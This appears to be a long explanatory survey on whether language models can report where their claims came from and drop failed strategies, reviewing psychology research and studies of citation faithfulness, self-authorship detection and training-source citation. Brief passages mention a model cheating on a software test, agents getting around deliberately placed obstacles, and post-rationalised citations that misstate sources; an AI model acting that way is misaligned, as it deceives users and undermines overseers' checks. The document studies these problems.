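# Whether language models can trace the sources of their beliefs and revise failed strategies

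## What it means to trace a source and to change a strategy

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, then use them to answer questions and summarise documents, and increasingly as agents. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and sees the result of each step before taking the next.

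A language model should be able to trace a source, which means telling whether a claim came from a document, from training or from something the model wrote earlier. It should also be able to change strategy when an approach keeps failing, instead of adjusting its details. Psychologists studied both abilities in people for decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their research.

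### Where a claim can come from

Suppose a tenant uploads a rental contract, asks a language model how much notice the contract requires, and gets the answer "two months". The model may have taken this from the contract, which is part of its context. Context is the text available to a model when it answers, including tool results and the conversation so far. Or the model may have relied on parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without a document. Two months may be a common notice period, so the model might have given the same answer without the contract. Or it may have guessed "two months" ten messages earlier, before the tenant uploaded the contract, and now be repeating its guess.

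Repeated guesses are a difficult case because a model's earlier output sits in its context beside the user's words and the documents, yet adds no evidence. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) warns that a conversational system that can't tell its own output from the user's will treat its own mistakes as facts the user supplied. An agent that works for hours has more chances to make this error because it accumulates a lot of its own text.

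A chat log labels each turn with its speaker, and a model can use those labels. Parametric knowledge has no equivalent. After training, a model can state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but it usually has no record of which page it learned this from. An answer can also combine sources. The model might take a clause from the contract and its interpretation of that clause from training, so the answer has no single origin. Short factual answers mostly avoid this problem.

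### Support, cause and report

Three questions about a claim and its source are easy to confuse: whether the source supports the claim, whether the source led the model to make the claim, and whether the model can report that it did.

Support is a relation between two texts, so anyone with the document can check it by reading. The cause of an answer is what led the model to produce it, and testing for it requires changing the document or the model and seeing whether the answer changes. A source report is the model's own statement of where an answer came from, and it is accurate only if it matches the cause.

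In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished correct citations from faithful ones in systems that retrieve documents and then answer with references to them. A correct citation points to a passage that supports the claim, whether or not the model used that passage. A faithful citation is correct, and its passage also influenced the claim. A post-rationalised citation is one that the model attaches to a claim it produced without the cited passage.

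Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model reads the answer in the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from training, then finds a document that agrees and cites it, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. The reader sees the same sentence and reference in both cases. If the model instead cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both post-rationalised and wrong. Conversely, a passage can shape an answer without supporting it.

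Some systems produce post-rationalised citations by design. They write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards, so the citations cannot reflect how the answer was produced. Other systems write the answer and the citations together, with the documents in their input, and those citations may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be.

Whether a model actually used the document it cites matters even when the document supports the claim. A reader who checks every reference can rely on correctness alone, but most readers do not check, and Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough to make checking hard. The model's source also affects what it will say when the document changes. A model that reads the contract and a model that recites the usual notice period look equally trustworthy while the contract specifies that period. If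 the landlord's next contract says three months, only the model that reads it will change its answer.

Wallat and colleagues derive two conditions that any faithful citation should meet. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should either change the answer or make the model rely on other evidence or its own memory. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, provided the answer stays the same. They ran the irrelevant-document test on one model, Command R+, by pasting short fragments of its earlier answers into other documents. In the worst condition, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time. Command R+ is now an old model, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the two conditions do not depend on it.

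### How people judge where a memory came from

Psychologists call the human version of this ability source monitoring. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the everyday examples of working out whether you took your medicine or only thought about taking it, and of forgetting who told you a joke and telling it back to them. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the framework that later researchers took up.

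Its central idea is that memories carry no label naming their source, so people infer the source from what the memory is like. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story as sound without pictures and concludes that it came from the radio rather than television. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for judging whether something happened or was only imagined. Two clues are useful for this: sensory detail, which tends to be greater in memories of real events, and traces of one's own thinking, which are more common in memories of things one made up. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* describes the two profiles as the reverse of each other.

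A person's judgement about the source of a belief is an inference, and it can be right without any direct view of what happened. The same is true of a model's judgement. If asked whether "two months" came from an uploaded contract, a model could infer that it did because the contract contains the phrase and people who upload contracts usually want answers from them. That would be a good guess, but anyone else looking at the same screen would make it too.

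### Explaining one's own behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) discussed that last possibility in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people mostly explain their actions by applying a ready-made theory about what usually causes that sort of behaviour, rather than by consulting any memory of what led to them.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

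An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows provides stronger evidence than the stocking study. Women read a long application from a candidate for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the candidate was attractive, had a superb academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the candidate and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. A separate group of observers, who never saw the application, read one-line descriptions of the details and guessed their effects.

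For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, but the observers' guesses correlated .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were between −.31 and .14, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

That standard seems right, though the case against introspection is weaker than its reputation suggests. Each of those correlations compares only five details. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to go wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* objects that similarity between subjects and observers is confounded evidence. Their answers would also match if the subjects had real access and the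 observers had a good theory. Nisbett and Wilson's claim was also narrower than many people remember. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that they doubted reports of why people act, but readily granted that people know what they are attending to or feeling.

In more recent work, people did beat the observers. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, with each option described by nine attributes. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the true weights by fitting computational models to the choices. For homes, the average correlation between reported and estimated weights was .80 in one study and .86 in another; for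 films it was .57. Observers saw all of a person's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, but their correlations were still lower by .17 for homes and .25 for films.

Individuals ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is fairly easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the average only slightly. Together, the two papers suggest that people have some access to how they choose in some settings, and that only the comparison with observers could have revealed this. The same comparison can serve as a control in studies of models.

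### Luchins's water jars

The classic demonstration about changing strategy uses a set of arithmetic puzzles that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. The solver must measure out a given amount of water using three unmarked jars. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* reproduces a version of the puzzles.

In one problem, jar A holds 21 quarts, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100 quarts. The solution is B − A − 2C: fill B, pour off enough to fill A, which leaves 106, and then fill C twice, which leaves 100. The next six problems have different numbers but can all be solved with the same formula, so a solver has little reason to look for another. The problem after those has jars of 28, 76 and 3 quarts and a target of 25. The same formula gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42, which misses the target. The solution is A − C, which means filling the 28-quart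 jar and pouring off 3 quarts.

A solver who gets 42 might pour off C a third time, which gives 39, and then a fourth, which gives 36. The solver has not tried these steps before, but they cannot work. Pouring A out of B leaves 48, and C removes three at a time, so the level goes from 27 to 24 and skips the target of 25. The mistake is assuming that every solution begins by filling B and pouring off A.

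A new attempt is structurally different if it drops the assumption that caused the failure, and a variation if it keeps that assumption. A − C is structurally different, while B − A − 3C is a variation. An attempt can look much like the old routine and still be structurally different. For example, one could fill B and bail out C seventeen times, since 76 − 51 is 25. This is impractical, but it drops the step with A, and it works. An experimenter therefore has to say which assumption is at fault before counting anybody's attempts as different.

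Practice can make the assumption harder to drop. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) reports an experiment in which 81 students did between 0 and 40 practice problems that only the long formula could solve. They then did two problems that either method could solve, one that the long formula could not solve, and two more that either method could solve. Only 22% of the students who did one practice problem used the short method on both of the first two problems, compared with 76% of those who did none. Yet nearly everyone with light practice found the short method once the long formula failed. The share who solved that problem was 95% with no practice and at least 89% in every group with up to ten practice problems, but it fell to 75% after 20 and 43% after 40. On the last two problems, only 29% of the most practised group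 used the short method both times. Each group had only about fourteen students, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between 95% and 43% is large.

Rigidity can mean using a clumsy method that still works, which wastes some effort, or continuing with a method after feedback has shown that it no longer works. The second kind is called perseveration, and psychologists measure it more often with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test than with Luchins's puzzles. It is the more serious problem for an agent because it can make the whole task fail. Luchins's puzzles would be a poor test of it, since they have been on the web for years and a model could recite the answers.

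### Why the two abilities belong together

An agent's program might keep failing to connect to a database because the agent has the wrong address. If the address came from the project's documentation, the documentation may be out of date. If it came from training, it may belong to an older version of the software. If the agent guessed it an hour ago and has been building on it since, the guess is the easiest of the three to discard. An agent that can tell these sources apart has some idea which belief to question first. Without that ability, it may treat the address as a settled fact wherever it came from and keep adjusting the timeout.

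This is a hypothesis about how the abilities connect, and a solver could well have one without the other. A solver can know that B − A − 2C came from practice and still use it. Another can find a method that works by trying things at random, without knowing where the bad assumption came from.

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience, argues more broadly for improving language models' metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. This includes habits like double-checking a line of reasoning at the right moment. Herd thinks language models are worse at metacognition than people, and that this accounts for much of their unreliability. Herd expects better metacognition to help them catch more of their own errors and agree less readily with whoever is asking. It should also make their behavior more consistent, since a model about to cheat on a software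 test might first notice that cheating goes against most of its training and instructions.

Herd concedes that the same improvement would raise capabilities and bring dangerous systems closer. Better self-monitoring would only make a model with bad aims pursue them more competently. Herd thinks the trade is probably worth it but does not claim to know. The evidence for the gap relies heavily on one study that compared what people said while thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models.

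The balance of benefit and risk may differ between the two abilities. An honest and accurate source report helps a model's supervisor at least as much as it helps the model. Skill at dropping failed assumptions is useful but carries more risk, because it also makes an agent better at getting around obstacles that someone put there on purpose.

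## Asking models where a piece of information came from

The most direct way to test whether a model can report where a piece of information came from is to control the source and then ask the model. This is easy within a conversation, because the experimenter can supply some of the text and let the model write the rest. It is much harder for facts learned in training, since few people outside a company know exactly what text its models were trained on.

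### Supplied and self-generated words

Psychologists have long used word pairs to study reality monitoring in people, and Ranjan and colleagues adapted the task for six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and the larger Llama 4. None of the six is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

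In half of the trials, the model sees a complete pair, such as "bed" and "pillow", and has to copy the second word. In the other half, it sees "bed" and a blank, and makes up a second word. It also labels the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, these questions came straight after each pair, either in a single message or over four consecutive turns. All six models labelled their own words correctly 100% of the time, but this was easy because the pair was still in the context and the blank revealed the answer.

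Results for supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3 was right 94.4% of the time with a single message and 100% over four turns, while the smaller Gemma was right 47.9% of the time over four turns, no better than chance.

Most of these errors began before the source question, when the model failed to copy the supplied word and wrote a different one. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. The smaller Gemma did this on 63.2% of supplied pairs in the single-message version. If a model sees "pillow" and writes "sheet", "internal" is a defensible answer because the model did generate "sheet" itself. For words copied correctly, the researchers estimated accuracy at about 91% for the smaller Gemma and at least 95% for the other models with reliable estimates.

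The smaller Gemma, however, got worse at judging sources as its copying improved. Over four turns it misread only 10.4% of supplied words, but the accuracy of its source judgements on the words it copied correctly fell from 100% to 53.5%.

### The same question after a delay

In the second experiment, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the first source question. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to classify the second word as supplied or its own. Each kind made up half of the pairs, so guessing would score 50%.

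The models correctly identified the source of 66.4% of supplied words and 47.6% of their own, the reverse of the pattern in the first experiment. Some conversations included feedback after every answer. In those without feedback, the gap was wider, at 76.3% to 38.5%.

This could mean that the models kept better track of supplied words, but it could also reflect a tendency to answer "external". A model that always gave that answer would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own without telling them apart. One version of the larger Gemma came close to this, mislabelling every one of its own words in 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback. People in word-pair studies show the same bias, often mistaking imagined words for supplied ones.

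Ranjan and colleagues separated habit from discrimination with a standard measure from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of its own words that the model labels internal, F is the share of supplied words that it labels internal, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A model that labels both kinds of words internal at the same rate scores zero, regardless of any bias toward one answer. An unbiased model that scores 2 is right about 84% of the time.

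Without feedback, most of the models scored close to zero. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Llama 4 is larger and did no better than the Gemma models on several measures. Ranjan and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much of a model is active at once, since Llama 4 uses only some of its parameters for each word. This is little more than a guess, because the study included only one model of that design.

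The delay also differed from that in a human experiment, where people can no longer see the pairs when the source question comes. Here the earlier turns stayed in the conversation, so a model could in principle look back at them. The low scores therefore suggest a failure to find or use text in the context, rather than forgetting. However, the researchers left the context length at the default setting of the software that ran the models. If that was too short for the longest conversations, the software would have dropped the earliest pairs, and no model could have answered questions about them.

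### What feedback changed

With feedback, accuracy was 56.5% for supplied words and 56.7% for self-generated ones, so the gap disappeared. But feedback did not help the models tell the two apart overall, since average accuracy was 57.4% without it and 56.6% with it. Feedback made the models less likely to answer "external", so they made fewer errors on their own words and more on supplied ones.

This is odd, because the feedback should have made the task easier. As the model worked through the pairs, each feedback message named the kind of pair the model had just completed, so the conversation contained written labels for what the test later asked about. However, each label came at the top of the message that introduced the next pair, so a model could easily have attached it to the wrong pair. The study did not check whether this happened.

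The average also obscures changes in opposite directions. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3's score improved from 2.01 to 2.28, while the smaller Gemma's fell to −0.95. A negative score means that the model told the words apart but gave them the wrong labels.

Misreading cannot explain the errors in this experiment, because the models often failed to identify the source of words they had copied correctly. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 67.9% of those they had misread. With feedback, these figures were 53.4% and 58.8%. Feedback also multiplied the odds of misreading by 3.7.

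The models' confidence also stopped indicating whether they were right. In the first experiment, they were more confident when they were right and less confident after a misreading. After the delay, their average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Ratings varied far more between models than between right and wrong answers.

Llama 3.3 is the most worrying case because it was the best at the task. With feedback and 10 pairs, its confidence predicted which of its answers were right worse than chance would, scoring 0.34 on a measure where chance is 0.5. This was partly because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, its confidence tracked accuracy better with feedback than without. But someone relying on the model's source reports doesn't know which kind a word is, so high confidence would still mislead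 them.

### Whole passages and newer models

Longer text should be easier to recognise than a single word, which carries almost no trace of who wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this on newer commercial models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted their own text into the model's side of the conversation and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

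Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, never disowned text it had written, but it caught only 9% to 35% of the insertions that argued against its usual preference. With inserted text and its own text weighted equally, its accuracy was 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are nearer the low end of its performance, since it caught 95% of the text inserted into its reasoning when given the most helpful prompting. But warning models about insertions in advance also led them to disown more of their own text.

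It is less clear what the models recognised. In transcripts of software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. In one batch, the testing software left hidden formatting tags in messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the text was not its own, and removing them changed its answers.

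These are inferences from surface clues, like the ones people make about their memories. They can be useful, but they fail when the clue is missing or misleading. If an agent wrote a mistaken guess an hour ago, the style will help it recognise the guess as its own. But if the agent tends to deny that its failures are its own, it may be least likely to recognise the guess after something has gone wrong.

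Models also react differently to their own text when nobody asks about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that each of the five chat models in their main comparison was more certain about the next word when reading its own responses than when reading another model's. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. When asked, models could also report that someone had inserted text, but that report depended on a different internal mechanism from the one behind this effect.

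### Naming the training document behind a fact

In all of these experiments, the context contained evidence about the source. When a fact comes from training, the context may hold no such evidence, but a model can still roughly report the source. In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model is asked for the capital of France and given a document that either supports the answer or is irrelevant. It answers "Paris" in both cases, attributing the answer to context in the first and to knowledge in the second. Whether these attributions reflect how the answer arose is a question about the model's internals. "Knowledge" covers everything the model was trained on, so it would be more useful to know which training document the fact came from.

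Models asked to name a source from memory often invent references. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried to train models to cite the documents they had learned from. They continued training existing open models, mainly two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, on a known collection of documents, each with a unique title. They then taught the models to answer questions without search and to cite documents by title. While a model was writing a citation, the software allowed only titles from the collection, so the model could not invent a document, though it could still cite the wrong one.

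Researchers compared two ways of attaching titles to facts. One of them, passive indexing, adds the title after each passage of a document in the hope that the model will connect the two. This teaches the model to produce a title after reading the passage, but a user's question rarely repeats the passage word for word.

Active indexing gives the model practice in using the titles by adding questions and answers to the training data, which another language model writes from the documents. Some questions name a document and ask about its contents, so the model learns to recall facts from a title. Others require information from several documents, and their answers give a title after each claim, which trains the model to recall where a fact came from. The added material was about seven times as long as the original documents.

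The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Precision is the share of its citations that are correct, and recall is the share of claims or answers that come with a correct citation. Each cell lists precision, then recall, in per cent.

| Source of the questions | No further training on documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 / 21.2 | 24.1 / 24.2 | 30.9 / 31.1 |
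| General web pages | 5.9 / 6.4 | 8.9 / 9.0 | 29.3 / 29.5 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 / 0.8 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 32.6 / 33.6 |
| New fictional documents | 0.9 / 1.3 | 2.4 / 2.5 | 24.4 / 25.7 |

Active indexing is a large improvement, but about seven in ten citations are still wrong. Larger models did better. The best precision on any of the four sets was 40.9%, from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Wikipedia questions. More practice material also kept helping, up to 16 times the length of the original documents, the most that Huang and colleagues tried.

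In the table, for Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counts as right if the document supports the claim. For papers and fictional documents, it must match the specific document the question is based on. The fictional documents are the cleanest test. People wrote them after the models' original training, so that training could not have included their invented facts.

### Memory for a source or a link to a title

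A model that names the right document might remember where it learned the fact, or it might have separately learned that the topic is associated with that title. Similarly, many people know that the madeleine scene comes from Proust without having read him, so they can name the source but have no memory of learning from it.

Huang and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this, in which the model picks the title that sounds most like the question. They trained a model on only the fictional documents and ranked all 6,822 titles by their similarity to each question and answer. The right title ranked 208th on average. The model's precision was 55.9% when the right title stood out as similar and 40.0% when hundreds of other titles were closer matches, so it had learned specific links between content and titles.

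Those links may not record where the model's knowledge came from, and the answer scores suggest that they often don't. On the scientific papers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 65.9 for answer accuracy with no further training on documents and 66.6 after active indexing, while its citation precision rose from 0.6% to 32.6%. The extra training barely changed how well it answered these questions and mainly taught it which title to attach. On the fictional documents, answer accuracy rose by about 8 points and citation precision by about 23. Many of the right citations must therefore accompany answers that were wrong or that the model could have guessed.

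A model can often infer which Wikipedia article should hold an answer without knowing the answer, because Wikipedia titles are mostly names of people, places and things. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained to cite but given no further training on documents, answered 34.7% of one set of trivia questions correctly, while 59.6% of its citations were right. Inferring sources from their titles can also produce errors. When asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to communications technology, one model cited a document called "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounds suitable but doesn't contain the claim.

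Passive indexing instead fails because recognising a document is much easier than tracing a fact back to it. After extra repetitions, a passively trained model ranked the right title first for 74.6% of the fictional documents when given the whole text, but scored only 6.0% when given just a question and its own answer. An actively trained model scored 95.2% and 54.2% on the same two tests.

I would therefore call the result of active indexing a learned association. It can still be useful, because a reader who gets the right title can check the claim. But if a model learned a fact from an anonymous web page, and later training paired the same fact with a titled report, the model would probably cite the report, and the reader couldn't tell from the citation that the model had first learned the fact from the web page.

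### Traces of when a model learned something

Better evidence for source memory would involve something the model can't infer from a fact's content, such as when it learned the fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on facts about famous people, replacing each name with a random string of letters. The model learned about one group of people first, then another. The strings themselves contained no information about this order.

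The researchers then trained the model on some of the strings to identify which stage each came from, and tested it on the rest. It chose correctly between two options 79.8% of the time. The model could not have reached that score by reasoning about the strings' content, so it must have retained some trace of its training history.

The trace is imprecise. Training the model for longer on one group made that group look more recent, so the signal mixes how recently the model learned something with how thoroughly. Measures of the model's confidence did not fully explain the signal. It was also much weaker for individual training examples than for the people they described. When both stages covered the same people but asked different questions about them, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could tell which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the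 time. Further training on a mixture of both stages erased even that weak signal.

Two papers from 2026 study related questions, but neither tests whether models can identify where a piece of information came from. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they picked up in later training, and describes such self-knowledge as unreliable in models without that training. It covers learned behaviours rather than facts learned from particular documents. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), 17 models answered multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer-science papers. The models recalled frequently cited papers slightly better (a correlation of 0.15). These questions measure what models know about papers, all of which they could have learned from other papers' reference lists.

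There is no known test of whether a leading model of 2026 can name the training documents behind its facts. The closest is Huang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4.1, a leading OpenAI model at the time. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for accuracy on the questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations were right. On the Wikipedia questions, its precision was 23.0%, below that of the much smaller Qwen model after active indexing.

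GPT-4.1 was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it had only three examples to learn from and no list of permitted titles. Its score of zero on web pages means little, since a language model had written many of their titles for the experiment. And because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training data, even a perfect score would have shown only that the model could name a suitable document. A proper test needs a model whose training data is public, or a developer willing to check its own model's answers against the data. OLMoTrace, a tool that Huang and colleagues mention, can do part of this by matching passages in a model's output to identical passages in its training documents. A match does not prove that the model learned the fact from that document, because the same words may appear in many places, and earlier research found that the training examples with the most influence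 on an answer need not contain the fact at all.

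## Editing documents to test whether a citation names the source used

A citation is a kind of source report, and researchers can test it by editing the documents and running the model again. They can change a fact and see which version the model gives. They can also keep the facts unchanged, copy a few words of the model's answer into another document, and see whether the model cites that document instead.

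### Replacing a date in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, edited the fact itself, a method they call counterfactual value substitution. A model answers a question using five retrieved passages. The researchers find a number, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. If the model gives the false number, it relied on the passages. If it repeats the original number, which is no longer in its context, it must have relied on parametric knowledge.

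In one case, the passages said that Apple made the first iPhone in 1967, and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered "June 29, 1967". That answer is wrong, but it came from the passages the model cited. In another case, the passages said that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, but the same model answered 1037 and still cited two of them.

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Llama 3.1 on 800 factual questions each. They left out cases where the number also appeared in the question, and discarded the 19% to 24% of cases where the second answer contained neither number.

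| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answers from memory | Rate | Memory-based answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

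Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, probably because larger models know more facts to fall back on. The evidence for this rise comes mostly from comparing the smallest and largest models, since the margins of error for the three larger models overlap. Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so something other than size matters too. The researchers also tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on questions that call for long explanations or lists, but found only seven memory-based answers.

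### How the edit itself changes the rate

These rates are about half those Abbas and colleagues first measured. Their original software replaced the number in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore have 2029 in its text, and a model that read 2016 in the title would count as answering from memory.

A blind check revealed the mistake. It disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. Depending on the model and the questions, between 31% and 95% of the supposedly memory-based answers gave a number that was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting for both leaks lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On questions that ask for lists, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. The uncorrected rates were all between 12% and 22%, and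 the researchers at first mistook this consistency for a real finding.

Older experiments may have had a similar problem. In one, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In another, researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to details in the swapped passages that still fitted the original name.

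The rate also rises the further the researchers move the date. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, it was 4.6% for shifts of two to five years, 8.2% for the default of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. It is reasonable for a model to reject a date like 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, and Abbas and colleagues concede that their test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. They consider the smallest shift the closest to a fair test. The prompt also affects the rate, which was 5.4% with no worked examples of a cited answer and 12.6% with four.

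The largest Qwen model often gave the planted answer while flagging a possible error, a response the test had no category for. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, with a note that the date might be an error in the information provided. In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, its answer included both numbers and an objection to the source. The smaller Qwen models produced only one such answer between them. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages because they assert the planted number. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

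People tended to disagree with the automatic label on such answers. Three annotators judged 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 mismatches, the label attributed the answer to the passages and the annotators attributed it to memory. Fifteen of those 18 answers followed the passage while disputing it. An answer that gives both numbers has drawn on both sources, so either label is only partly right. This kind of answer is also the most useful to a reader, because it shows that the passage and the model's memory conflict.

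### Memory-based answers that still carry citations

In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the memory-based answers included a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation where an answer came from. The citations on memory-based answers are wrong, because the edit had removed the original number from every passage. For example, when the passages were edited to date *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of them.

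Abbas and colleagues tried to detect memory-based claims by checking whether the passages supported them. They used four entailment models, which are small language models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. On the answers of all six models, the average score was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Showing their main checker only the cited passage didn't help. On the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, it rated the memory-based claims as better supported than the others.

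According to the researchers, a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so checking for agreement reveals no error. This is true of ordinary documents, where such a citation can be correct, so even a perfect checker should approve it.

But this can't explain the experiment's result, because after the edit no passage agreed with the memory-based answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the cited passage contained the answer's number for none of the 35 memory-based answers and for 96.5% of the cited answers that came from the passages, so a plain text search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment models evidently classified passages about the right subject as support even though the date had been changed. A better checker could fix that, but no check of textual support can detect a post-rationalised citation to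 a passage that happens to support the answer.

### Copying four words into another passage

Wallat and colleagues planted fragments of the model's earlier answers in other documents without changing the facts. They reported that Command R+ cited the altered document 57% of the time when it looked relevant but had gone uncited, 55% when the answer already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and added a control that the original lacked.

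One of their questions asks who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model answers Heath Ledger and cites passage 1, an excerpt from an article about Ledger that confirms this. Passage 4 summarises the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers copy four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of passage 4 and run the model again. The model gives the same answer but now cites passage 4, although passage 1 is still there and supports the claim.

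The researchers chose whichever four consecutive words of the claim had the most letters. Their prompt allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original citation to cite the planted passage. Command R+ could attach several citations to one statement, which may partly explain why its rates were so much higher.

### Subtracting the control

A raw rate shows how often the model cites the altered passage. To find out how often the planted words caused it to, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate without them:

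Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

P(cite | planted) is the share of claims for which the model cites a passage after words are planted in it. P(cite | control) is the same share when the planted words are missing and everything else is unchanged. On Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, the model cited the passage for 52 of 371 claims with the planted words and for none without them, a difference of 14.0 percentage points. The difference was 9.1 and 14.8 points on two other sets based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9 points on a set based on web pages.

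The zero follows from the design, because the researchers had picked a passage that the original answer did not cite for the claim. Removing the four words restored the original passages, and the software always chose the most likely next word, so it gave the same answer again.

The control made a large difference when the words were added to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The table shows the results for Natural Questions.

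| Where the words went | What counted | With the words | Without them | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited passage | Citation on the matching sentence | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Passage brought in from another question | Citation on the matching sentence | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | Citation anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
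| Passage cited for another sentence | Citation on the matching sentence | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | +13.0 |

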